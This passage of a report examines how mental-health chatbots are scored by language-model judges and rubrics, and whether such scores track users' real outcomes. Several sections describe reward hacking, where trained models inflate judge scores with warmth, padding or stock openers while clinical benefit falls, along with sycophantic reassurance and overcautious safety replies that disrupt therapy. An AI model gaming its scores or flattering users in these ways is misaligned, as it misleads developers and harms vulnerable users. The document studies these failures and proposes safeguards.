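| Existing chatbot 2 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Existing chatbot 3 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Chatbot 3, trained to be warmer | 10 | 3 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Chatbot 3, trained to challenge better | 7 | 9 | 7.4 | 8.2 |

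The judge ranks the three existing chatbots in the correct order because the warmer ones also happen to challenge users better. But the easiest way to raise chatbot 3's score is to replace its awkward questions with kind sentences, which raises the score from 6.8 to 8.6 while the benefit to users falls. Learning to challenge better would have helped users far more, but would have raised the score by only 0.6. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without the model intending anything.

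Rubrics with many small criteria have a similar weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a judge adds up points, an easy criterion can count as much as a hard one. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescored them. Naming a specific item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9. When they trained the model on such scores, its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

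In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) at Sword Health, the company behind MindEval, report the same thing in counselling. They used psychologists' preferences to build a reward model, which predicts how much a psychologist would like a reply, and then trained a counselling model to raise that prediction. The prediction rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the counselling model's MindEval score peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and fell to 3.37 by the end. About 60% of its replies then began with "Okay", up from almost none. A psychologist comparing individual replies has little reason to mind an "Okay", but a user who sees it in most messages would probably notice.

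This experiment shows that a model can game a reward even when the reward is based on preferences collected from clinicians. It can't show that users would have been worse off, because MindEval scores also come from a language model.

### Training on the CTRS

In *TherapyGym*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to score well on the CTRS. It held 17,920 short conversations with simulated patients, four for each patient profile drawn, and the algorithm made the higher-scoring ones more likely. TherapyJudge, which agrees moderately well with CBT practitioners, supplied the reward:

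reward = nine CTRS items, each divided by 6 − 0.1 × number of safety failures

The scoring covers four possible safety failures, including failing to address a crisis. The published formula adds the nine items, but a caption describes an average. With a sum, ignoring a crisis lowers the reward as much as losing 0.6 of a point on one item, such as homework. With an average, it lowers the reward as much as losing 5.4 points across the nine items. The average seems more likely, because the researchers mention that a penalty of 0.2 often made the whole reward negative early in training.

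| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CTRS skills (0–1), TherapyJudge | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| CTRS skills, two CBT practitioners | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| CTRS skills, one outside clinician | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Failure to address a crisis, TherapyJudge | 60% | 10% |
| Failure to address a crisis, two CBT practitioners | 50% | 20% |

The clinicians, who didn't know which model they were rating, saw nearly the same improvement in skill as the judge did. The samples were small, with 20 conversations per model for the practitioners and 10 for the outside clinician. If the model did equally well on all eleven items, the practitioners' score of 0.57 would be about 38 out of 66, just below the usual threshold for competence. The model also improved on guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques, which were not part of the reward, so it learned more than tricks for the nine items that were.

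Much of the gain from training may have come from learning what scores well on the scale. The original prompt instructed the model to do little more than act as a professional CBT therapist and be concise. When the researchers used the judge's feedback to rewrite the prompt, without changing the model, the skill score rose from 0.23 to 0.49. With training, the score reached 0.59 in the same comparison, so rewriting the prompt alone produced a gain almost three-quarters as large.

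The researchers also trained a model without the safety penalty. Its skill score on the CTRS still more than tripled, to 0.53, but it failed to address a crisis in 70% of cases, up from 60% before training. A developer who looked only at the CTRS would have missed that the model had become worse at handling crises.

*TherapyGym* did not find the kind of disagreement between judge and clinicians seen in the warmth example. One reason may be that training was fairly short. Baldo and colleagues' model wrote about 100,000 replies in training, and its MindEval score rose before it fell. Another may be that the clinicians and the judge both used the CTRS, which doesn't measure excessive agreement with the client, so neither could have recorded it.

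### Attunement at the expense of persistence

In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) gave each reply two scores, so they could see what a model lost as well as what it gained. In motivational interviewing, when a client argues against changing, the counsellor needs to take the argument seriously without dropping the subject. The researchers therefore scored replies from 0 to 3 on both goal persistence (keeping the change under discussion) and relational attunement (meeting the client's position and respecting their right to decide).

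They trained three open models on pairs of replies to the same client, one good and one bad. In the main experiment, the bad reply always confronted the client, for example by lecturing them. A judge then compared each trained model with its original version on 142 messages in which clients resisted change. In the table, 50% means no difference.

| Model | Trained model judged more persistent | Trained model judged better attuned |
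|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 55% |

All three models lost persistence, and only two gained any attunement. In one exchange, a client says they don't drink beers in a row but have five or six over an evening. The original Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The trained version called the client's distinction a good point and agreed that the way of drinking mattered more than the total. A rater scoring only for warmth might well prefer the second reply.

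A model can become more attuned without becoming less persistent. When Chen and colleagues told the untrained Qwen3 to respect the client's autonomy and keep the conversation's direction open, it did better on attunement than it did without those instructions 81% of the time, with no significant loss of persistence. Training against confrontation seems to have removed useful pushing along with the lectures. Training against the opposite fault, giving in to the client, changed little because the original models rarely gave in. The developer should therefore find out which mistakes her chatbot makes before she decides what to penalise.

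Chen and colleagues had to fix the persistence score before they could use it. Two language-model judges scored whether a reply kept the conversation on the change topic (2 or more) or drifted away from it (1 or less), and their kappa was only 0.33. The researchers added a rule that a judge could give 2 or more only if it quoted the words that kept the conversation on the topic, and kappa rose to 0.60. The second test used different replies, but they don't seem to have been easier to score, because agreement on attunement, whose wording hadn't changed, fell. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used a similar quoting rule to fix a judge that had been giving answers credit for claiming to be correct.

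Human coders had more trouble agreeing on persistence. Three people with two years of counselling training reached an average kappa of just 0.13, largely because one of them counted pushiness as persistence. They worked from a plain-language version of the scale, so the quoting rule might have helped them too. Their majority choice still matched the judge's in 76% of the persistence comparisons that had a clear winner.

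### When safe behaviour disrupts a treatment

Training already rewards most chatbots for being helpful and avoiding harm. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* argues that this teaches them habits that interfere with therapy. The researchers tested four models on 250 moments from synthetic sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which clients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress it causes. The models also did 146 CBT exercises, each requiring them to challenge an unhelpful thought and offer a more balanced one. For 29 more exercises, the researchers added signs of serious distress, such as a mention of self-harm.

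Three language models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) judged the replies. In the exposure task, they nearly always gave full marks for acknowledging distress, but their scores for therapeutic appropriateness were much lower in the more serious cases.

| Model | Exposure: routine (12 cases) | Exposure: near crisis (175) | Exposure: imminent risk (6) | CBT: overall, ordinary | CBT: overall, added distress |
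|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

In one case, a client relived a car crash and described being unable to move. The reference reply only asked for a distress rating, which kept the client in the memory. Qwen told the client they were safe in the room and guided them through a slow breath. Three of the four models used the phrase "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their exposure replies. Gemini sometimes treated memories as live emergencies, and told a client recalling a hostage situation to follow instructions from the authorities on the scene.

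These examples are convincing as failures of exposure therapy, but the study's evidence for the claim in its title is weaker. It didn't compare any model with a version that had no safety training, so it can't show that safety training caused the failures. No clinician checked the scores. The imminent-risk scores are based on six cases, and Sonnet's is 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. The figures also don't fit well with the researchers' claim that the same models failed in both treatments. Qwen and Gemini did badly in exposure therapy and were almost unaffected by the added distress in CBT, while Sonnet was the best at exposure therapy and lost points in CBT.

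The rubric's false-reassurance item measured whether a reply avoided minimising distress or falsely resolving it. The three judges' kappa on this item was −0.001, which means they agreed about as often as they would by chance. That may be because nearly every reply received the same mark, but either way the item couldn't separate good replies from bad ones. For appropriateness, Opus gave an average score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, apparently because GPT-5.4 judged the replies as ordinary supportive conversation. An exposure-therapy chatbot trained on GPT-5.4's scores might learn to soothe people when they need to stay with their anxiety.

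### Why kind reassurance can keep anxiety going

Suppose a man with health anxiety feels a twinge in his chest and asks a chatbot whether it is serious. A reassuring answer brings relief, which makes him more likely to ask again when the doubt returns. He never finds out that the fear would have faded without an answer. In exposure therapy, being told "you are safe" can likewise stop a client from learning that they can bear the distress without comfort.

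A chatbot is particularly well suited to this cycle because it can keep answering the same question. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person's account of using ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years, warns that an agreeable, always-available chatbot can become a new way to check repeatedly. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) analysed online posts by people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and found more than 25 about using AI compulsively. Some people used it for reassurance, and others to confess or make decisions. One person described asking about one worry after another until their OCD got worse.

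A rater who sees only one reply can't see whether the user keeps coming back for reassurance. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a simulated teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone and already has an appointment. She says that reassurance helps for "maybe twelve minutes" and asks for it anyway. GPT-4.1 offered to be a kind voice and to keep repeating comforting truths. The judges gave it 9.0 on a scale for holding back advice, against 4.5 for GPT-5. That score may be fair, but it would be a poor guide to whether she will soon need reassurance again.

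There is still a good case for caution. Exposure depends on a therapist who has assessed the client and can follow up, but a general chatbot given a description of a gunman may be unable to distinguish a memory from a story or a call for help. Sonnet lost points in CBT for several check-ins that came after a client had mentioned thoughts of self-harm, and many clinicians would have asked about that too. A suicidal person could die if the chatbot doesn't ask about their safety, whereas unneeded comfort may waste part of an exercise.

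Cautious models can also give warnings, which frighten anxious people. *Position* (2025) argues that overcautious health advice from language models harms users with anxiety and OCD. It accepts that these users should avoid seeking reassurance from chatbots, but points out that many don't know they have a condition, so a chatbot can't rely on them to mention it.

With an unknown user, the most sensible default is probably to check for danger, answer the question once, and avoid repeating the answer. The developer can score this with questions a judge can check against the whole transcript, such as whether the user had already asked the same thing and whether the chatbot gave the same comfort again. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* includes a scenario in which a simulated user with OCD keeps asking for reassurance, and it tests whether the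 chatbot keeps giving it or gently sets a limit. The stricter rules of exposure therapy should apply only if the developer's chatbot delivers exposure therapy.

### Safeguards during training

The developer's first protection is a held-out judge, whose scores she never uses for training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the held-out judge's scores fall, she should stop training and go back to an earlier version of the model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that this warning is useful even if the held-out judge is biased, because a fixed bias can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise.

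The held-out judge should come from a different model family. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to raise their scores from a small Qwen judge with long replies and needless affirmation, but these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. A different judge with the same rubric will still miss whatever the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions and checked them with three stronger judges. With a weak training judge, the share of newly earned medical credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The developer should therefore ask at least one held-out judge which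 conversation was better, without giving it the rubric.

Fresh clinician ratings can catch habits that no judge was told to look for, provided that clinicians read whole conversations from the newly trained model. She will need new ratings after each round of training, because fixing one set of habits can make room for another. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs of replies that illustrated the bad habits. The counselling model then found mostly different ones, and its MindEval score fell again. (They selected the pairs automatically, so new ratings from psychologists might have worked better.)

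Continual checking helped more. Every five training steps, a language model, GLM 5.2, looked for new habits and could add a penalty for one. With these penalties, the MindEval score ended at 3.80 instead of 3.37. GLM 5.2 also judged MindEval, which could have favoured the method, but a different judge found a similar advantage.

The developer can also pair measures that pull in opposite directions, such as warmth and challenge, and combine them so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. *PERM* (2026) does this for three aspects of empathy with the harmonic mean, which stays low if any of the scores is low. For two scores it is

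2 × warmth × challenge ÷ (warmth + challenge)

In the earlier example, chatbot 3 starts with a harmonic mean of 6.5. Training it to be warmer but worse at challenging users would lower that to 4.6, and training it to challenge them better would raise it to 7.9, so the version that helps users more would now get the higher reward.

Results from real training are more modest. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 against both confrontation and giving in, persistence was 42% and attunement 58%, close to the results of training against confrontation alone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped criteria so that a model earned credit only for meeting all of them, and added conditions that cancelled the credit. These changes raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still below the untrained model's 54.1. Paired measures also protect only the qualities the developer includes,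 so a score for warmth and challenge would not stop a chatbot from starting most of its replies with "Okay".

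## AI conversations in which users' outcomes were measured

All of these safeguards compare one score with another. Some researchers have instead tracked how people were doing for weeks, or even a year, after they talked to an AI system. Most of these researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot works, but the developer has the narrower question of whether a quality score predicts who improves or which chatbot helps more.

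As with human therapists, a rating that predicts which users of one chatbot improve may not predict which chatbot helps more. Suppose three users of each version rate their alliance with it, and their PHQ-9 scores fall over the following month:

| | Alliance rating (1–5) | Fall in PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2, 3, 4 (average 3) | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) |
| Version B | 3, 4, 5 (average 4) | 2, 4, 6 (average 4) |

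Within each version, a user who rates the alliance one point higher improves by two points more. Across all six users, the correlation between rating and improvement is 0.66. But version B has the higher average rating and the smaller average improvement. This could happen if version B flattered everyone, which raised each person's rating by a point and reduced their improvement by a point.

### Trials of chatbots built for mental health

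Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* describes the 2025 trial of Therabot, run by the Dartmouth researchers who developed the chatbot. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) compared an AI platform with group therapy for students in Israel. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting a friend. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, with ordinary ChatGPT. All four trials assigned people to groups at random.

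| Chatbot | Participants | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with symptoms | 8 weeks | Waitlist | After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points, against 2.63 on the waitlist |
| AI platform in Israel | 995 distressed students | 12 weeks | Group therapy; waitlist | GAD-7 scores fell by 2.17 points more than with group therapy and 2.15 more than on the waitlist; PHQ-9 scores fell by 1.99 more than on the waitlist |
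| Flourish | 486 American students | 6 weeks | Waitlist | Positive emotions were 0.33 standard deviations higher; no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress |
| ChatMind | 147 adults | 3 weeks | ChatGPT; no chatbot | PHQ-9 scores improved more than with no chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT |

People on the Therabot waitlist improved more than 40% as much as people who used the chatbot. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single chatbot session, and its control group improved even more relative to the chatbot group. Among the 173 people who answered a month later, distress scores had fallen by 9.84 points with the chatbot and 7.26 in the control group. Without a control group, the whole 9.84-point drop would have looked like the chatbot's effect.

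Therabot's advantage over the waitlist was 3.5 points, less than the five points that count as a clinically relevant change for one person. Some of that advantage may come from Therabot users expecting to get better, because people on a waitlist know they are still waiting.

In the study from Israel, the chatbot's advantage in reducing anxiety was almost the same over group therapy as over the waitlist. Group therapy therefore reduced anxiety by about as much as waiting did, so the comparison can't show how the chatbot would do against an effective human treatment. Group therapy improved wellbeing somewhat more than the waitlist did, and the chatbot did better than both.

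Students in the Flourish trial were not a clinical sample, so many of them had little depression or anxiety to reduce. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The authors who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties.

Only Kuta compared two chatbots directly, ChatMind and ChatGPT. ChatMind follows a form of therapy that helps people find small steps towards a solution. Kuta didn't score the conversations, but clinicians would probably score ChatMind's sessions higher for structure than a free conversation with ChatGPT. Kuta found no significant difference between the two on any outcome, but the trial was too small to rule one out. It was planned to detect only a very large effect, and a trial with groups of 44 and 60 people would often fail to detect a difference of less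 than half a standard deviation. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Kuta also recruited partly through a wellbeing app that belongs to ChatMind's parent company.

The developer also can't use results from separate trials to compare chatbots. Therabot's 3.5-point advantage on the PHQ-9 is larger than the Israeli platform's 1.99, but the Therabot participants had clinically significant symptoms, and the students on the Israeli platform may have had less room to improve.

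### Alliance ratings and improvement

Shoshani and colleagues also had students rate their alliance with the AI platform. Higher ratings went with greater improvement in symptoms, with a standardised coefficient of −0.58 (negative because symptoms fell). If this were an ordinary correlation, alliance would account for about a third of the variation in improvement, compared with 8% in human therapy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from structural equation modelling, which often corrects for measurement error. The association is also among users of one platform, so it doesn't show that a platform with higher alliance ratings would help people more.

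Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 305 adults with symptoms who used Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Two of the four authors worked for the company. Users rated their alliance with Ash at week 2, and these ratings explained 9% of the variation in PHQ-9 improvement at week 6, a correlation of 0.3. This is about the same as with human therapists.

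The timing makes this better evidence than a rating collected at the end, although early improvement could still explain some of it. The study had no control group and included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire. The share of them still using Ash fell from 97% in the first two weeks to 43% in the last four. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations on average, but the researchers classed almost half of the users as non-responders.

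Hull and colleagues ran the chatbot Ash on ten clinical test scenarios, and it passed 87.7% of the time. This is a quality score of a kind, but all 305 users had the same chatbot, so it can't explain why some improved and others didn't.

When the same person reports both the alliance and their symptoms, the two can correlate even if the alliance has no effect. A person who fills in both forms on a good day may answer both more cheerfully, and a person who is ready to make changes may both cooperate with the chatbot and recover. Some people also give favourable answers to most questions. If one such influence correlates at 0.6 with the alliance rating and at 0.5 with reported improvement, and nothing else connects the two, their correlation will be

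0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

This is as high as the correlation in the Ash study. The shared influence would have to correlate at about 0.76 with both to produce a correlation of 0.58, so it probably doesn't explain the whole association in the Israeli trial. But it could explain a good part of it, and early improvement could explain more.

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute shows how easily such a correlation can mislead. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, and roughly three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their wellbeing had improved more than that of people who hadn't followed it.

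Without the control group, this would look like evidence that the advice worked. But people who followed advice about their hobbies had improved at least as much compared with those who hadn't. On average, the people who discussed problems ended up no better off than those who discussed hobbies. Following advice may be good for people whatever it is about, or people who follow advice may simply be more motivated, or keener to report good news. (One of the authors worked for Limbic, which makes therapy software, and another had done so during most of the work.)

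### Time spent with the chatbot

Companies can measure engagement without asking users anything, which makes it a tempting proxy for outcomes. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 1,284 new users of Ash. Three of the four authors were affiliated with Slingshot AI. After four weeks, and adjusting for their answers at the start, people who had used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes reported slightly better sleep, relationships and life satisfaction, and left home on more days.

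Each of these measures of use explained only about 0.6% to 1.2% of the variation. Given two people, the one who used Ash more would also have improved more only about 52% or 53% of the time. The number of messages a user sent didn't significantly predict any of the four outcomes. The analysis included only people who answered the week-4 questionnaire, so it left out anyone who stopped answering because Ash wasn't helping.

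Heavier use of general-purpose chatbots has been associated with worse outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), seven of them at MIT and four at OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the study lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so those having a bad month may have talked for longer. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

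*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with lower wellbeing, which was mostly explained by heavier users spending less time with other people. These indirect associations were tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations. The second survey measured current chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't establish which came first. For example, someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and talk to a chatbot instead.

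*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) provides better evidence of causation, because the researchers had some participants stop using AI and compared them with a control group. In a follow-up survey of 442 people two weeks after the break ended, those who had taken the break still used AI less and were still less lonely. This suggests that heavy use causes some loneliness as well as resulting from it.

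A developer therefore can't decide in advance whether more time with her chatbot is a good sign, because total minutes wouldn't show whether users are benefiting. People who return to a therapy app for another exercise may be helped by it, but hours spent with a companion chatbot may replace time with friends.

The trial by Fang and colleagues also compared versions of ChatGPT, by randomly assigning people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text, and were slightly less lonely at the end. But the analysis compared people who had spent equal amounts of time with ChatGPT, so it would have hidden any harm the engaging voice did by keeping people talking for longer.

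### Liking a chatbot and feeling understood

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the best test so far of several popular proxies. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm, chatty and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

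The table compares the warmer, relationship-seeking versions with the colder ones. The first six measures run from 0 to 100, and the last two combine standard questionnaires, including the WHO-5 and short forms of the depression and anxiety scales.

| Measure | Difference between warmer and colder versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
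| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

A developer who chose by likeability, engagement, mood or how understood users felt would have picked a warmer version every time, but her users would have been no better off after a month. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small benefit to emotional health. The failure of feeling understood to indicate benefit is particularly important because empathy scales and the bond items of the Working Alliance Inventory are meant to measure something similar.

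Helpfulness ratings matched the outcome better, since they also didn't differ between the versions. This doesn't show that they predict the outcome well, because random answers would also have shown no difference.

The participants came from the general population and talked for only five to ten minutes at a time, so warmth might matter more to people in distress. Participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, so a one-day test would have greatly exaggerated people's preference for warmth.

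Proxies can also disagree with each other. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) compared two versions of Woebot Health's own self-help chatbot, Woebot, over two weeks with 160 adults. One version used generative AI to reply and the other followed fixed rules. Users confirmed that 98% of the generative version's summaries of their problems were right, compared with 69% of the rules-based version's.

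This large difference in understanding barely affected how people felt about the chatbot. Satisfaction averaged 23.5 out of 32 for the generative version and 24 for the rules-based one, and ratings of the bond were identical at the end. People exchanged more messages with the rules-based version, which understood them less (342 exchanges on average, against 267), perhaps partly because they had to correct it. A developer would therefore choose a different version depending on whether they judged by accuracy or by message count. The trial didn't measure symptoms, so it can't show which choice was better for users.

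Users' accounts of how an app helped them also need checking against measured outcomes. When Cachia and colleagues asked students what using Flourish was like, 58% volunteered that it had improved their wellbeing. The questionnaires showed small gains in positive emotions, belonging and resilience, but no improvement in depression, anxiety or stress. A company with only the comments could easily have advertised the app as a treatment for those last three.

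Some effects may not appear in any rating of the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed personal problems with an AI system in 12 sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic version affected how they felt about talking to other people, which a question such as "How helpful was this chat?" would not measure.

### Mood at the end of a conversation

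A developer without ratings could compare how users write at the beginning and end of a conversation. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) did this with conversations drawn from a set of 131,484 in which people sought emotional support, advice or company. An automated tool scored the feelings expressed in users' first three and last three messages on a scale from very negative to very positive. On average, conversations about coaching, counselling, companionship and relationships ended slightly more positively than they began.

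Anthropic called the absence of a clear downward spiral reassuring, but warned that the structure of a conversation could produce the same pattern. Suppose a user begins with "He left and I can't stop crying" and ends with "ok, what time does the pharmacy open?" Her messages go from very negative to neutral, though she may feel the same. People usually describe a problem before discussing what to do about it, so their tone would improve somewhat even if the chatbot didn't help. An average can also hide a small number of conversations that got much worse.

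Asking people about their mood avoids this problem, but two randomised trials suggest that their answers are still a poor guide to later wellbeing. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had just discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had just discussed a hobby, but the difference had gone two to three weeks later. A developer who judged the conversations by mood immediately afterwards would have preferred the ones about hobbies, although they had no longer-term advantage.

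Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer versions improved people's mood more after each conversation, the opposite of the immediate effect described above. But this advantage shrank over the month and never appeared in the questionnaires on emotional health, so this study also found no lasting effect.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to talk about their feelings or British politics. In the first session, people found the emotional conversations more engaging and liked the chatbot more. After a month, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who had discussed politics. The difference is very small, but it is the opposite of what the early ratings would have predicted. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations took the place of something more useful, rather than doing direct harm, because those participants ended up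 about as well as people who had talked to the AI only once.

### Chat histories with a single questionnaire

Researchers sometimes have years of conversations but only one measurement of symptoms. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who donated their ChatGPT histories and completed the PHQ-8. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. The authors work at the University of Pennsylvania, which funded the study with the Walton Family Foundation.

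People with scores of 10 or more had a larger share of conversations about mental health (5.7%, compared with 3.1%) and used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. ChatGPT also seemed to agree with them more uncritically. A developer who saw this pattern in her own logs might conclude that uncritical agreement makes people depressed.

The difference was not robust after the researchers controlled for the topic, the model and other characteristics of the conversations. People with more symptoms had brought different problems to ChatGPT, and those problems tended to get different replies. Differences in topic could distort any quality score in the same way. If a judge is harsh on conversations about loneliness, chatbots will look worse when they talk to lonely people. A single questionnaire also can't show whether anybody improved, so these histories can't show whether a quality score tracks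 outcomes.

Researchers may become able to estimate symptoms from conversations. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to predict PHQ-9 scores from conversations with an AI therapy system, and its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the actual scores of 422 users. The average error was 4.22 points, nearly as large as the five-point change that matters clinically, so the predictions are too rough to show whether one person got better. Ordinary chats seem to contain much less information about symptoms. When Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify people with high scores from language alone, their best model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while the model trained on therapy conversations scored 0.88 on its own test.

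These predictions estimate how ill someone is, not how well the chatbot treated them. A severely depressed user can have an excellent conversation.

### The missing comparison between AI systems

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores transcripts from several AI systems for therapeutic quality and then checks whether users of the higher-scoring systems improved more. Rollwage and colleagues at Limbic came closest, but they measured quality and outcomes in different groups of people. In the trial with blinded clinicians, they compared AI systems on the CTRS after a single session. They measured recovery among users of one product that was already in use.

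City AM's press release *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* says this second part covered 19,674 transcripts from nearly 9,000 people. Among users whose conversations relied most on Limbic's clinical reasoning layer, 51.7% recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less exposure to it. The blog summary *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* (2026) says only about 800 users had symptom data, collected over about ten weeks.

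A gap of 19 percentage points would matter a great deal if the layer caused it, but nobody randomly assigned users to more or less of the layer. Users willing to work through therapy exercises may have triggered it more often and also been more likely to recover. Limbic reports that greater exposure also went with higher clinical quality, but two separate associations with exposure don't establish that better-scoring conversations led to more recoveries.

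Outside mental health, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) came closer to the right design. Users of the Google Health App talked to one of three chatbots before a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the transcripts, and users reported how prepared they felt. The two chatbots with a structured plan got higher ratings for thoroughness than the basic one, and their users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Encouragingly, the clinicians and users favoured the same systems. But the users answered immediately after the conversation, and feeling prepared for an appointment is much closer to what the clinicians rated than recovery from depression is.

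The two trials involving the UK AI Security Institute have most of what such a study needs, because the researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of a model and measured their wellbeing weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues gave half of the participants who discussed a problem a version with more detailed safety instructions, which drew on CBT and goal-setting. This made no difference to wellbeing, though a judge looking for those techniques might have scored that version higher.

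Scoring the transcripts from these trials would take relatively few resources, but it might not reveal much because wellbeing hardly differed between the versions, apart from a small benefit when GPT-4o had personal information about the user. Even a perfect quality score can't predict which system helps people more if all of them help about equally. A convincing test would need at least some systems that leave their users clearly better or worse off than others do.

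## Testing a quality score against outcomes and stating what it shows

A company with new users every day can run a small version of the missing study itself. The developer can ask some of next month's users to complete one questionnaire before they start and another some weeks later, then check whether the people whose conversations scored higher improved more. It is too late to do this for the people behind her 10,000 transcripts.

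### What a better benchmark can't settle

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, explain why transcripts alone aren't enough. They divide the assumptions behind a health benchmark into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversations, such as that test users write like real ones. A team can check these by comparing test conversations with a sample of real ones, and can fix the benchmark if they differ. Outcome assumptions concern what happens outside the conversation, such as whether people follow the advice or whether a proxy measure tracks the clinical outcome. Even a perfectly realistic benchmark can't test these, so testing them requires studies of users.

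To show how much each kind can matter, Raman and colleagues reanalysed a trial by Bean and colleagues in which people used language models to identify medical conditions.

| Test | Correct | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers a doctor's complete description | 95% | – |
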